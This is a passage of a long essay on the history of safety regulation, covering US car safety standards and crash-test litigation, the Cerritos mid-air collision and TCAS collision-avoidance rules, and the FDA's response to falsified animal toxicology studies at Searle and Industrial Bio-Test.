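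Some federal law was probably coming anyway. The Johnson administration had sent Congress a bill about three weeks before Roche apologized, and the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022) traces the legislation to Ribicoff's hearings, which began eight months before the book appeared. Both the Levin Center and the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress report that the final law was much stricter than the administration's draft. The scandal probably explains a good part of the difference, because it had made the industry awkward to defend. Daugherty cites Nader's biographer, Justin Martin, who similarly thinks that features such as padded dashboards might eventually have become standard but that Nader's campaign brought them sooner.

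### The second collision

When a car hits a tree and stops, the people inside keep moving at their original speed until something stops them, usually the steering wheel, dashboard, windshield or the ground outside. Engineers call this the second collision. The severity of the injuries depends largely on the distance over which the body slows down. If a body slows evenly from speed *v* over a distance *d*, its deceleration is *v*²/2*d*. At 30 miles an hour, a head that stops within five centimeters undergoes about 180 times the acceleration of gravity. A restraint that spreads the stop over 75 centimeters reduces this to about 12 times, so car designers can prevent injuries even when they can't prevent the crash.

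Most of the research behind this idea came from aviation. Hugh De Haven became interested in people who had survived falls from great heights, and in the early 1940s he began research at Cornell University on plane crashes. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979) describes his "packaging" principle, which treats passengers like fragile goods that need holding in place. In 1953 De Haven and two colleagues published a study of 1,039 survivors of light-plane crashes, which showed that belts protected people well. The aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss had recommended belts as early as 1915.

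The Air Force used rocket sleds to find out how sudden a stop the human body can withstand. It found that a person wearing a belt and harness could take a force of 4,870 pounds without injury. It then put Colonel John Stapp in charge of an automobile crash research program, because road crashes were sending more of its people to hospital than anything else.

Sergeant Elmer Paul of the Indiana State Police began the systematic work on road injuries in 1949, when he had officers record in detail how people died in crashes that they might have survived. De Haven's group at Cornell extended the method to non-fatal injuries and to counties in Indiana, Maryland and North Carolina, where patrolmen and doctors filled in long forms on every wreck for sixty days. The group's 1954 report estimated that 20 per cent of crash victims were injured because they were thrown out of the car. Ejection more than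 doubled the risk of significant injury, although most people at the time thought it safer to be thrown clear. The group recommended seat belts and stronger door latches.

The American Medical Association had already urged manufacturers to consider seat belts, and the American College of Surgeons soon did the same. Ford compared 81 cars with belts and 81 without, matched for factors such as weight, type of accident and speed of impact. The cars with belts did about 60 per cent better on injuries of every degree. The sample was small, but the result agreed with the evidence from aircraft.

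### Whether safety sells

By 1955, manufacturers had a fair amount of evidence that seat belts were a sound idea, but the belts themselves were still poor. A pair for the front seat cost about $30 and took a mechanic two or three hours to install. When Consumers Union tested 39 brands in 1956, 26 failed. The American Standards Association had tried to write a specification, but the Automobile Manufacturers Association called this premature, and the project ended.

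GM dominated the manufacturers' association and opposed seat belts outright. In 1955 an industry committee under GM's safety engineer, Howard Gandelot, concluded that it would be unethical to recommend belts until someone showed that they did more good than harm. Gandelot was impressed by an experiment at Ohio State University in which researchers strapped drugged dogs into window-washers' belts and dropped them in a cage. Ford and Chrysler rejected the committee's report, and the association never published it. GM also pointed out that Nash, a smaller manufacturer, had put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that people had used only 1,000 of them.

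Ford tried to sell its 1956 models on safety. Robert McNamara, who ran the company's Ford division, put a third of a $21.8 million advertising budget into promoting it. Stronger door latches and a steering wheel that collapsed slowly under the driver's weight were standard, while belts and dashboard padding cost extra. One buyer in seven ordered belts, far more than Ford had expected. But Chevrolet, with new styling and a string of racing wins, pulled ahead in sales. Early in 1956 Ford's management told its publicists to go back to styling and performance, and the industry concluded that safety does not sell.

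Ronan disputes this lesson. Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5 per cent that year, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6 per cent, and Ford's share of new registrations rose slightly. Some Ford officials believed the campaign had sold an extra 200,000 cars. Ronan also repeats Nader's account that GM executives pressed former colleagues at Ford to end the campaign, but this account needs evidence beyond Nader's word.

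The figures make it hard to argue that the safety campaign hurt Ford, but they don't show that it helped. Nobody knows what Ford would have sold without it, and six in seven buyers still declined seat belts after the industry's biggest safety promotion to date. A company that doubted it could recover the cost of safer design had little reason to go first. A legal requirement removes that worry by making its competitors spend the money too.

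### The standards of 1967

The stated purpose of Congress's *Public Law 89-563* (1966) was to reduce both accidents and the deaths and injuries that result from them, so the law covered the second collision from the start. Congress left the technical details to the government but allowed less than five months to settle them. Initial standards, "based upon existing safety standards," were due by 31 January 1967. The agency that became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published them on 3 February, and they took effect at the start of 1968.

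*An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978) traced the origin of each of the 22 original standards for passenger cars.

| Origin | Standards |
|---|---|
| GSA purchasing specifications, wholly or partly | 16 |
| Standards of engineering and standards bodies | 3 |
| Existing industry practice (seat belt installation) | 1 |
| Commerce Department regulations (seat belt assemblies) | 1 |
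| No supporting research (wheel nuts and discs) | 1 |

Roberts's 1964 law, which applied only to the government's own cars, had in effect produced a first draft of national regulation. The steering column standard is an example. Research at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory had identified the column as one of the places where a design change would prevent the most injuries and deaths. Manufacturers, chiefly GM, then spent more than eight years developing energy-absorbing columns, and the GSA wrote a specification for them. The new agency rewrote the specification as Standard 203, which allowed no more than 2,500 pounds of force on the chest of a dummy torso striking the steering wheel at 15 miles an hour. By then every GM car and some Chryslers had such columns.

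Bunch and Kubacki report that the industry approved of all the original standards except the one on wheel nuts, although it had gone to court over an early version of the rule on padded interiors. Their source had monitored the standards for the manufacturers' trade association, so the approval mainly suggests that the rules were easy to meet. Manufacturers complained mostly about the deadline. They resisted harder when the agency went beyond existing practice. In 1970 it proposed testing steering columns at 20 miles an hour with a lower limit on the force, but it dropped the proposal after every manufacturer that responded said no data supported the change.

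### A test dummy in court

Standard 208 at first required only that cars have seat belts. By the agency's figures, 20 to 30 per cent of people used their lap belts and no more than 5 per cent used a lap belt and shoulder harness together. In July 1969 it therefore proposed "passive" restraints, which work without any action by the occupant. In practice this meant airbags, and the agency wanted them in new cars by January 1972. After many revisions, the rule allowed manufacturers to use belts in the meantime but required full passive protection by August 1975. To comply, a manufacturer would crash a car into a barrier at 30 miles an hour with instrumented dummies inside, and their readings had to stay below set limits. The rule also included side-impact and rollover tests.

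Chrysler, Ford and others sued. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit agreed with the agency on most of the large questions but ruled against it on the crash-test dummy. The court held that the agency could demand technology that manufacturers had not yet developed and could prefer airbags to belts.

The agency had taken its specification for crash-test dummies from the Society of Automotive Engineers. The specification allowed the neck to be stiff, floppy or anything in between, and the neck's stiffness affected the forces on the head. The rules for the chest and head were also loose. Two dummies could both meet the specification and still give different readings in identical crashes. The society's committee said it had written the document for researchers and that the document could serve only as a guide. The agency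 kept the specification because it was the best available.

The Act required standards to be "stated in objective terms," and the court drew three demands from this:

1. The test must give identical results whenever someone exactly repeats the conditions.
2. A rational test procedure must be able to demonstrate compliance decisively.
3. The result must come from measuring instruments, not from anyone's opinion.

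A manufacturer certifies its own cars and faces heavy penalties if they fail, so it needs to know that the government's test will give the same result as its own. The agency had promised not to penalize a company if the test dummies caused the difference. The court called this promise illusory because officials would still have to decide what had caused it. Under the ruling, the agency could require manufacturers to invent a safety device, but not to invent the instrument for measuring its performance at the same time.

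These demands concern repeatability. The judges expressly left open whether the dummy was a good guide to what happens to a human body. A dummy could therefore have satisfied the court and still predicted injuries poorly. A solid block of steel, for example, would give consistent readings but no information about broken ribs.

Judge William Miller dissented from this part of the ruling. He thought the Act required the safety standard to be objective, but not the equipment used to check compliance. In his view, "objective" needed to mean only "measurable," and the injury limits met that requirement. He also warned that the majority was indefinitely postponing a device that could save many lives.

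The court ordered the agency to delay requiring passive restraints until a reasonable time after it had specified a better crash-test dummy. NHTSA published a detailed specification eight months later, in August 1973, but the airbag rule took far longer. In 1976 the Secretary of Transportation was still choosing among five options, one of which was to do more research. In 1977 his successor ordered passive restraints, starting with large cars of the 1982 model year. One group sued because it thought the devices were unproven, and Nader's side sued because it considered the timetable too slow. An appeals court upheld the order in 1979 in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*. The Reagan administration withdrew it in 1981, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the withdrawal was arbitrary. A new rule began to take effect in stages with 1987 models.

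Miller was therefore right about the delay, but the missing specification explains only a small part of it. The omission may have had a larger indirect effect, because the agency lost the months when its rule had the most momentum and opponents gained time to organize.

### The Corvair on trial

The government tested the Corvair at Nader's request. He wrote to the Secretary of Transportation in September 1970, and the following year NHTSA engineers in Texas compared a 1963 Corvair with five other cars, including a Ford Falcon and a Volkswagen. GM had already stopped making the Corvair in 1969, after sales fell steeply. *This Day In History* dates the start of that fall to the publication of Nader's book.

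Most cars run wide in a hard turn. According to NHTSA's *Evaluation of the 1960-1963 Corvair Handling and Stability* (1972), the early Corvair did too until sideways acceleration reached about 0.4 g (0.4 times gravity). Above that, it turned more tightly than the driver was steering, and at 0.6 g even a skilled driver lost control. Since drivers rarely attempt more than about 0.3 g, the agency concluded that the car was not abnormally likely to go out of control or roll over, and that it handled at least as well as some of its contemporaries. Three outside engineers found the investigation adequate, according to *Unsafe at Any Speed* by the Corvair Society of America, an owners' club.

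The finding is weaker than Corvair enthusiasts suppose. NHTSA acknowledged that experts had not agreed on how to test handling and that nobody had checked its tests against real driving. Ate Up With Motor's *Reconsidering the 1972 NHTSA Report on the Corvair* also found that the engineers tested every car only with its maximum recommended load. Weight in the back of an early Corvair changed the angle of the rear wheels. Jerry Titus, a racing driver and journalist, had reported in 1960 that the back end broke away suddenly in fast turns and that sandbags behind the driver cured it. An associate of Nader's had asked the agency to test the cars fully loaded in addition to other tests. The result may be accurate for a Corvair full of people and luggage, but it does not show how the car behaved with only a driver.

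The case for federal safety standards depended little on whether the Corvair handled badly. Handling affects whether a crash happens, while the strongest research of the 1950s was about what happens to people in a crash. That research gave Congress and the agency good reason to require padded dashboards even if everything GM said about the Corvair was true. When NHTSA published its report, six years after the Act, there was still no federal standard for handling. The charge against the Corvair mattered politically, though, because GM gave the Corvair lawsuits as a reason for investigating Nader.

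### Counting the lives

Predictions of how many lives seat belts and safer interiors would save varied widely from the beginning. Ford, which was selling belts, believed that putting them in every vehicle would cut annual deaths from 40,000 to 20,000. The Cornell researchers declined to give a figure.

Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety calculated the best-known later estimate, 3.5 million deaths averted in fifty years, which appeared in The Nation's *On 50th Anniversary of Ralph Nader's 'Unsafe at Any Speed'* (2015). Nader and Consumers Union had founded the center, and *The Nation* had published Nader's first article on car safety, so neither the center nor the magazine was neutral. Ditlow worked out how many people would have died each year at the 1966 rate of 5.50 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, then subtracted the number who did. By 2014 the rate had fallen to 1.07,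 and the calculation for that year is 167,956 minus 32,675, or about 135,000 deaths averted.

This estimate counts every improvement since 1966, though Ditlow gives some of the credit to better roads and to laws on drunk driving, belt use and helmets. It also assumes that the death rate would have stayed the same for half a century without the 1966 laws. According to Weingroff's figures, the rate fell from 6.65 in 1953 to 5.06 in 1960, before there were any federal standards. If it had kept falling at that pace from 1966, it would have reached about 0.8 by 2014, lower than the actual rate, and the same subtraction would show no lives saved by the laws that year.

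That answer isn't believable either, because the rate had begun to rise again in the early 1960s and the evidence that belts and better interiors protect people does not depend on national trends. But a method that can give 135,000 or zero for the same year, depending on the assumed trend, cannot measure what the Act did. A sounder estimate would take one standard at a time and compare injuries in similar crashes between cars with and without the feature, as Ford did with its 162 cars.

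## The Cerritos collision and airborne collision avoidance

On 31 August 1986 an Aeromexico airliner and a small private plane collided in clear weather over Cerritos, a suburb of Los Angeles, killing all 67 people on the two planes and 15 people on the ground. Sixteen months later Congress ordered airlines to install the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a cockpit device that detects nearby aircraft. The version for airliners, TCAS II, also gives pilots instructions to climb or descend. Unlike the car safety law, this requirement followed a clear focusing event. But engineers had been working on such a device for thirty years, and a deadlier collision over San Diego in 1978 had not led to a requirement.

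### Two planes in clear air

The airliner, a DC-9 with 64 people on board, was arriving from Tijuana under the direction of a Los Angeles controller. The other plane, a single-engine Piper, had left Torrance eleven minutes earlier with a pilot and two passengers, bound for Big Bear in the mountains to the east. Its pilot was flying by sight and was not talking to any controller, which the rules allowed outside controlled airspace. The Piper then strayed into the Los Angeles Terminal Control Area, which pilots needed a controller's clearance to enter, according to a review of the San Diego and Cerritos collisions by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and runs American air traffic control. The planes collided at right angles at about 6,560 feet, and neither pilot seems to have tried to turn away.

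The controller never warned the DC-9 about the Piper. According to *Landmark Accidents*, by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots, he was busy changing the DC-9's arrival and dealing with another small plane that had entered the controlled airspace. The Piper appeared on his screen as a small triangle with no altitude beside it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, suggested in its *Safety Recommendation* (1987) that controllers might overlook such triangles because most belong to planes flying legally above or below the controlled airspace. The radar computer could not warn him either, because it detected converging planes only when both were sending their altitude and the controller was already tracking them.

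That left "see and avoid", the rule that pilots in clear weather must look out for each other. Visibility was 14 miles. A later study of the view from each cockpit found that the DC-9's captain could have seen the Piper for 65 seconds, slightly left of straight ahead. The Piper's pilot could have seen the DC-9 only by looking far to the right, through the other windshield. Two planes on a collision course at steady speeds also stay at the same angle to each other, so neither pilot sees the other plane move across the windshield.

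Lincoln Laboratory, a research center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had been measuring how well pilots spot other aircraft. It flew a plane near pilots who did not know that the test was about lookout. They spotted it 56 per cent of the time, at a median distance of just under a mile. At 190 knots, the speed the controller had last assigned to the DC-9, a plane covers a nautical mile in 19 seconds. Pilots with a prototype TCAS display spotted the other plane 86 per cent of the time, at a median distance of 1.4 miles.

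Aeromexico's lawyers told investigators that its crew could not possibly have avoided the Piper, according to *Aeromexico Says FAA Failures Led to Disaster* in the Los Angeles Times. The cockpit study doesn't support that claim, but the laboratory's tests suggest that a competent crew could easily have failed to see the Piper. The NTSB put the main blame on an air traffic system that had no automatic backup for the people in it. It listed the Piper's unauthorized entry and the limits of "see and avoid" as contributing factors.

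### Seconds instead of miles

On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. The Flight Safety Foundation lists clouds, crews busy showing passengers the view, and poor traffic advice among the factors. Congress set up the FAA two years later. The airlines had already begun looking for a collision-avoidance device of their own, and the collision made them try harder. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, explains in *Air Safety* that they wanted a backup to ground control and some protection where ground control did not reach.

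Such a device has to decide when to sound an alarm. Distance is a poor guide, because two miles is plenty of room between planes that are closing slowly and very little between planes flying head-on. John Morrell of the Bendix company proposed using time instead. The device divides the range, the distance between the planes, by the speed at which that distance is shrinking:

time in seconds = 3,600 × range in nautical miles ÷ closing speed in knots

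Two planes 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots would meet in 36 seconds. At 75 knots, the closing speed in the San Diego collision, they would take 288 seconds. An alarm set to sound at a fixed distance of 2 nautical miles would give 12 seconds of warning in the first case and 96 in the second.

Some early designs needed no cooperation from the other aircraft. They failed because two pilots trying to avoid each other may dodge the same way, so the planes need a radio link to coordinate their maneuvers. By the early 1970s three manufacturers had systems that worked in staged encounters. The FAA tested them and found that they would give too many false alarms around busy airports. Worse, each system detected only aircraft carrying the same system, so the first airline to buy one would have gained almost no protection. The FAA concluded that it would have to require a large part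 of the fleet to carry the same equipment.

In 1976 the FAA rejected these systems in favor of its own design, the Beacon Collision Avoidance System. It worked with transponders, the radios that answer ground radar with an identifying code and, in better models, the aircraft's altitude. More than 100,000 aircraft, about 65 per cent of the American fleet, already had one, so even the first airliner with the new system could detect most of the planes around it.

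### San Diego

On 25 September 1978 a Pacific Southwest Airlines Boeing 727 overtook a Cessna near San Diego and hit it, killing 144 people. The 727's crew had told the controller they could see the Cessna, but then lost sight of it and did not clearly say so. A ground computer warned a controller that the planes were converging, but he took no action because he believed the crew still had the Cessna in sight.

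The NTSB mainly blamed the crew. In the recommendations the FAA lists from its report, it called for radar service at San Diego and other busy airports, and for less reliance on pilots to keep themselves apart. The FAA already had the equipment for this. Controllers could have used radar to separate the two planes in the area where the 727 was flying, but the procedures did not require it.

The idea of an airborne system was already familiar in 1978, because the NTSB had been calling for one since 1969. Officials were also paying attention to air accidents, which the transport officials in Kingdon's study were discussing the following year. But the FAA lacked a device that worked near large airports, where collisions were most likely. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *TCAS Development and the Federal Role* (1989), the beacon system caused too much radio interference in crowded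 airspace, and the remedy required expensive ground equipment. In *TCAS* (1989), Harman describes the work at Lincoln Laboratory and admits that reliable tracking did not always seem feasible in the early years. The transponder signals dated from just after the Second World War and were meant for radar on the ground. Between two aircraft, an echo off calm water could be stronger than the direct signal, and replies from several planes could overlap.

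The engineers were not allowed to modify existing transponders, so they had to solve these problems in the new device. They relied mainly on an antenna on top of the fuselage, which picked up less of the echo, and they made the receiver briefly ignore weak signals after a strong one. A new kind of transponder, Mode S, replied only when called by its own address, which stopped the replies from overlapping. Better computing allowed a unit in the cockpit to track many planes at once. It also let developers test the alarm rules, which the MITRE Corporation wrote for the FAA, in millions of simulated encounters.

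After the San Diego collision, the FAA asked whether the device could have prevented it. Lincoln Laboratory put an experimental unit in a 727, leased a Cessna, and flew them near Boston along the paths of the San Diego planes. The unit tracked the Cessna in time in every run. In June 1981 the FAA's administrator, J. Lynn Helms, chose an improved version that needed no ground equipment and named it TCAS.

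The 1978 San Diego collision sped up research on airborne collision avoidance, and by 1986 the FAA had a system it could require. San Diego killed 62 more people than Cerritos, so the readiness of the technology probably explains the timing of the requirement better than the size of the disaster does. Officials may also have acted in 1986 partly because Cerritos was another collision of the same kind.

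### How TCAS II chooses an instruction

TCAS II sends a signal to the transponders of nearby planes about once a second. It works out each plane's distance from the delay before the reply, reads the altitude in the reply, and estimates the closing speed from successive distances. It then uses Morrell's calculation to estimate the time until the planes are closest and the time until they are at the same altitude.

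The alarm times depend on altitude. In the version the FAA described in 2011, a plane between 5,000 and 10,000 feet gets a "traffic advisory" at 40 seconds, which shows the pilots where to look. At 25 seconds it gets a "resolution advisory", an instruction such as "climb". In the example of two planes 6 miles apart and closing at 600 knots, the pilots would already have had the traffic advisory for four seconds. The instruction would come after another eleven seconds, when the planes were just over 4 miles apart.

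An alarm based only on the time left before a collision can come too late when two planes are closing slowly. At half a mile apart and a closing speed of 20 knots, they would take 90 seconds to meet, but a slight turn could bring them together much sooner. TCAS II therefore also sounds the alarm at a fixed minimum distance. It has a similar threshold for altitude, so planes already at close altitudes can set it off even if neither is climbing or descending.

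To choose between a climb and a descent, the computer projects its own plane's path for each, assuming that the other plane will keep flying as it is. According to Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, it also assumes that the pilot takes five seconds to react, then pulls up or pushes down at a quarter of the force of gravity until the plane is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute. With 25 seconds' warning, that moves a plane in level flight about 460 feet, more than the 350 feet of separation that TCAS II is designed to provide at this altitude. The computer generally picks the direction that gives more separation, avoids crossing the other plane's altitude if possible, and issues the mildest instruction that provides enough separation. If both planes have TCAS II, the units exchange messages so that one plane climbs and the other descends.

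The airborne collision avoidance system never tells pilots to turn, because its antenna measures the other aircraft's direction with an error of about 8 degrees. That is accurate enough to show a pilot where to look, but not to choose safely between turning left and right.

False alarms remained the hardest issue to compromise on. Harman reports that pilots received about one instruction for every 30 flight hours. A 1983 MITRE study estimated that airliners came dangerously close to another plane about once in 100,000 flight hours, so pilots would get more than 3,000 instructions for each such encounter. The airlines' trade association at first wanted pilots to obey every instruction. Pilots wanted a traffic display and some discretion, and the standards eventually allowed both.

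### Nineteen days

On 19 September 1986, nineteen days after the crash, FAA administrator Donald Engen told reporters that the agency would require TCAS on large airliners. "We're going to force the issue," he said. Until then the FAA had let manufacturers and airlines decide whether to adopt the system. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA to Order Collision Alerts Put on Airliners* reported that the agency had spent more than $50 million on research and that equipping about 3,000 planes, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, could cost up to $300 million. One official complained that private industry had made no move to develop and sell a product.

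Engen's reason was that the technology was now ready, and the newspaper described the FAA as motivated "in part" by Cerritos. Pressure for a requirement had begun before the crash. In 1985, after a commuter plane and a private plane collided near San Luis Obispo, California, the NTSB had asked the FAA to speed up work on TCAS and then require airlines to install it. In June 1986, GAO had started an inquiry into the program for Senator James Exon of Nebraska. TCAS would probably have gone on sale without Cerritos, but the FAA had shown no sign of giving up its voluntary policy.

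The FAA published a proposed rule in August 1987. On 30 December President Reagan signed a law that required TCAS II by 30 December 1991 on every airliner with more than 30 passenger seats in American airspace. The law also covered foreign airlines, which mattered because the DC-9 at Cerritos belonged to one. The FAA had already proposed a three-year timetable and expected to issue its final rule in late 1988, so Congress barely changed the date, but the FAA could no longer move it. About half of the 70 comments the agency received raised concerns about the schedule, but the final rule of January 1989 had to keep the deadline for large airliners.

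These concerns had some basis, because TCAS II was only partly ready at the time of the crash. An industry committee had published its technical standards in 1983. Piedmont Airlines had flown an early unit for about 900 hours in regular service, but with the display hidden from the pilots. Airline pilots did not use TCAS on scheduled flights until March 1987, and nobody had yet built production units with the full ability to coordinate maneuvers. The price was also uncertain. In November 1985 the FAA had expected $50,000 to $60,000 a unit. When GAO reported in early 1988, the estimate was about $100,000, perhaps falling to $60,000 in large quantities, plus $7,200 for installation. The FAA had promised the system by mid-1985 and now expected it in early 1990.

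The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found no fundamental flaw in TCAS II. But it worried that airlines might equip their whole fleets and then discover a fault, and it recommended a trial on 15 to 30 per cent of airliners during 1990. Congress passed a second law that replaced the schedule and ordered an evaluation in everyday service (Gambarani, 1990, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) Transition Program*). Airlines now had until the end of 1993 to install the system.

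Regular service began in June 1990, and the evaluations found faults. A revision in May 1993 reduced unnecessary alarms at low altitude and corrected an error in how the system handled planes crossing each other's altitude. The two extra years gave engineers time to fix problems before every large airliner had the device, but also left some passengers without it for longer.

### The altitude that the Piper did not send

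TCAS II can tell a pilot to climb or descend only if it knows the other plane's altitude. The Piper at Cerritos had a working transponder, but it was an older type that sent an identifying code and no altitude. If the DC-9 had carried TCAS II, its crew would have received a traffic advisory showing the Piper's distance and direction, but no instruction to climb or descend. The advisory might have been enough to prevent the collision, since such advisories helped pilots find other planes in Lincoln Laboratory's tests. The NTSB claimed only that TCAS on the DC-9 together with an altitude-reporting transponder on the Piper would have prevented the accident.

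The Cessna in the San Diego collision did report its altitude, so TCAS II was a better match for that collision than for Cerritos, even though only Cerritos led to a requirement.

A second rule, issued in June 1988, dealt with the gap by requiring altitude-reporting transponders within 30 miles of the main airports in terminal control areas, in and above certain other controlled areas, and generally above 10,000 feet. The FAA had proposed wider use of the transponders in June 1987, and the December law ordered it to complete the rulemaking. Earlier rules had required them in only 9 of the 23 terminal control areas. Los Angeles was one of the nine, so the Piper's entry without one already broke the rule. But a pilot who does not know he is in controlled airspace will not follow a rule that applies only there. The 30-mile zone extends well beyond the boundary of the terminal control area, so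 a pilot who strays into the area should already have the equipment.

MITRE's estimates show how much this second rule mattered. Its 1983 study counted near mid-air collisions, in which planes pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

| Equipment | Flight hours per near mid-air collision | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| No TCAS II | 100,000 | |
| TCAS II | 236,000 | about 58% |
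| TCAS II, with altitude reporting on all other aircraft | 1,900,000 | about 95% |

TCAS II alone cuts the risk to a little under half its original level. Altitude reporting by the other aircraft then cuts the remaining risk by a factor of eight. GAO repeated these figures without checking the underlying studies, and the 1988 rule did not cover every aircraft, so the 95 per cent reduction in risk was an upper limit. Still, Harman cites a 1983 estimate that the other aircraft was reporting its altitude in only 61 per cent of an airliner's close encounters, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

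The NTSB thought better warning software for controllers would probably have prevented the Cerritos collision too, but again only if the Piper had sent its altitude. Cerritos was therefore stronger evidence for the transponder rule than for TCAS. The San Diego collision was the best argument for an airborne system, because the ground computer gave a warning that the controller did not pass on to the 727.

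Neither rule helped private pilots as much. From 1975 through 1986 there were 329 mid-air collisions in American airspace, and 290 involved only private and other non-airline planes. AOPA supported wider altitude reporting but opposed making its members buy TCAS, arguing that collisions were a minor risk to them compared with other accidents. The FAA agreed not to require it.

### The fall in collisions

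*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that the worldwide rate of mid-air collisions involving jet airliners has fallen nearly a hundredfold since 1970, to about one in 650 million flight hours, while traffic has grown eightfold. At today's 75 million flight hours a year, that is roughly one collision every nine years. Collisions are so rare that a single one can change the rate a great deal, and the fall also reflects better radar, training and air traffic control. Comparing the number of American collisions before and after the law would be even less informative, because only two had involved large airliners in the fifteen years before 1989.

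Simulations give a better idea of the effect of TCAS itself. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that it cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one of the two planes has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews follow its instructions. In 2002, two planes with TCAS collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew obeyed a controller's order that contradicted it. TCAS also gives no climb or descend instructions below about 1,000 feet, so it could give none before the 2025 collision near Washington.

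## Falsified toxicology studies and Good Laboratory Practice

In the 1970s, American regulators relied on companies to test drugs, food additives and pesticides for safety, in their own laboratories or in ones they hired. In 1975 and 1976, FDA inspectors compared the reports of some animal studies with the laboratories' own records. They found that many of the studies were careless and that laboratories had made up some of the results. The agency responded with Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), binding rules that contained almost no new science but set out how laboratories must plan, record, check and archive safety studies.

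### Reports without records

In a long-term toxicity study, a laboratory typically feeds a chemical to groups of rats at several doses for about two years and keeps a control group that gets none. Technicians weigh the animals and record deaths, pathologists examine tissue under a microscope, and the laboratory compares the groups. A few hundred rats produce many thousands of entries, but the FDA usually saw only the final report, in which the company or its laboratory had summarized them in tables.

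Officials had some warning that this was unsafe. The Cancer Letter's *"Sloppy" Searle Studies Described by FDA at Kennedy Hearing* (1976) reports that Senator Gaylord Nelson of Wisconsin reminded the FDA that its commissioners had complained ten years earlier that companies withheld animal data. The National Cancer Institute was also already using an alternative, in which, according to its director, Frank Rauscher, staff dealt directly with the laboratories they hired, saw the raw data and cross-checked the results. The institute was paying to find out whether chemicals caused cancer, so neither it nor its contractors had much reason to want the chemicals to appear safe.

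### Searle

G.D. Searle, a drug company near Chicago, made the heart and blood pressure drug Aldactone and developed the sweetener aspartame. In July 1975, FDA officials told Senator Edward Kennedy's health subcommittee that they doubted the integrity of the company's data. The agency suspended its approval of aspartame that December, before the sweetener had gone on sale.

In January 1976 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, told the subcommittee what the inspectors had found so far. Searle had not sent the FDA a 1973 report from an outside pathology firm, which found that liver and testicular tumors became more frequent as the dose of Aldactone rose. In one study, staff had cut lumps out of three live animals and left the animals in the experiment. Two of the lumps were malignant, and Searle did not report them to the FDA. Two Searle pathologists had disagreed about the same set of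 slides, and the company submitted only the second opinion, which was much more favorable to the drug. After another pathologist left, somebody changed the diagnoses on his tumor chart. A report that Searle's scientists wrote to correct the mistakes in one study contained many new ones.

Adrian Gross (1987), a veterinarian on the FDA's team, quotes the final report of March 1976 in a letter to Senator Howard Metzenbaum. The inspectors had audited 25 studies, 11 of them on aspartame, and concluded that the FDA had "no basis" for relying on Searle's data. They argued that random errors make a harmful effect harder to detect because they blur the difference between treated and control animals, but did not claim that every error was deliberate.

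Suppose that a chemical raises the share of rats with tumors from 10 per cent to 30 per cent, and that a laboratory gives it to 50 rats and keeps another 50 as controls. A well-run study would find tumors in about 15 treated rats and 5 controls, a difference that chance would rarely produce. If the staff accidentally swap a quarter of the rats in each group, the expected numbers become 12.5 and 7.5, and a reviewer could easily put the difference down to chance. A company has less reason of its own to prevent such carelessness in a toxicity study, where it hides harm, than in a trial of whether a drug works, where it would hide the benefit and hurt the company.

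A bad study is also hard to repair. The FDA and a group of university pathologists later re-examined 15 of the aspartame studies. According to GAO, the pathologists reviewed 12 and found few if any discrepancies that would significantly affect the results. Gross replied that the pathologists could look at old slides but could not tell what the rats had eaten. In one study of a breakdown product of aspartame, FDA inspectors found a Polaroid photograph, taken by Searle's own technicians, showing coarse particles of the substance in the feed. Rats could have eaten around them. The FDA's food center answered that the diet may have been well mixed, because some effects increased with the dose. Gross called this a non sequitur. That is too harsh, because such a pattern is some evidence that rats in the higher-dose groups ate more of the substance. But it doesn't show how much they ate, which regulators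 need to know to set a safe limit. The FDA approved aspartame for dry foods in 1981 and for carbonated drinks in 1983.

### Industrial Bio-Test

Schmidt had said in January 1976 that it was prudent to assume the problem was industry-wide. By the summer the FDA had evidence from a much larger operation, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) in Northbrook, Illinois, which tested chemicals for companies and government agencies. IBT ran about 22,000 toxicology studies, between 35 and 40 per cent of all those done in private American laboratories.

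FDA inspectors visited IBT in April 1976, and Gross went with two colleagues in June. They focused on a 22-month rat study of Syntex's arthritis drug Naprosyn, which the FDA had approved that March. The study appeared to be the only long-term cancer test of the drug. At a March 1977 hearing, published by the U.S. Senate as *Preclinical and Clinical Testing by the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1977*, officials said that original records were missing, that the inspectors could not be sure which animal was which, and that IBT had not told Syntex about all the tumors.

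Inspectors could find some faults from documents alone. IBT's preliminary and final reports on an antiviral drug, Virazole, gave different numbers of deaths for the same first six months, and parts of the final report suggested that the rats came from a study of another substance. The FDA also compared IBT's internal records with its report on another drug, isoprinosine, and Gross concluded that the report understated the number of tumors and was "replete with false information". Clients were also checking IBT's work by then. The drug company Sandoz wrote to the FDA that the records of its IBT study listed some animals as having died more than once and others as having disappeared and later reappeared.

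A federal grand jury later described the falsification in more detail. The indictment in *United States of America vs. Joseph C. Calandra* (1981) named IBT's president, Calandra, and three other men. It charged that IBT had:

- reported blood and urine tests on the Naprosyn rats that nobody had done;
- described two mouse studies, of a herbicide and another pesticide, as lasting 18 months when they had lasted 14;
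- given results for a group of mice in those studies, supposedly fed a known carcinogen for comparison, that had never existed;
- left many dead animals out of its tables, and added replacements without saying so.

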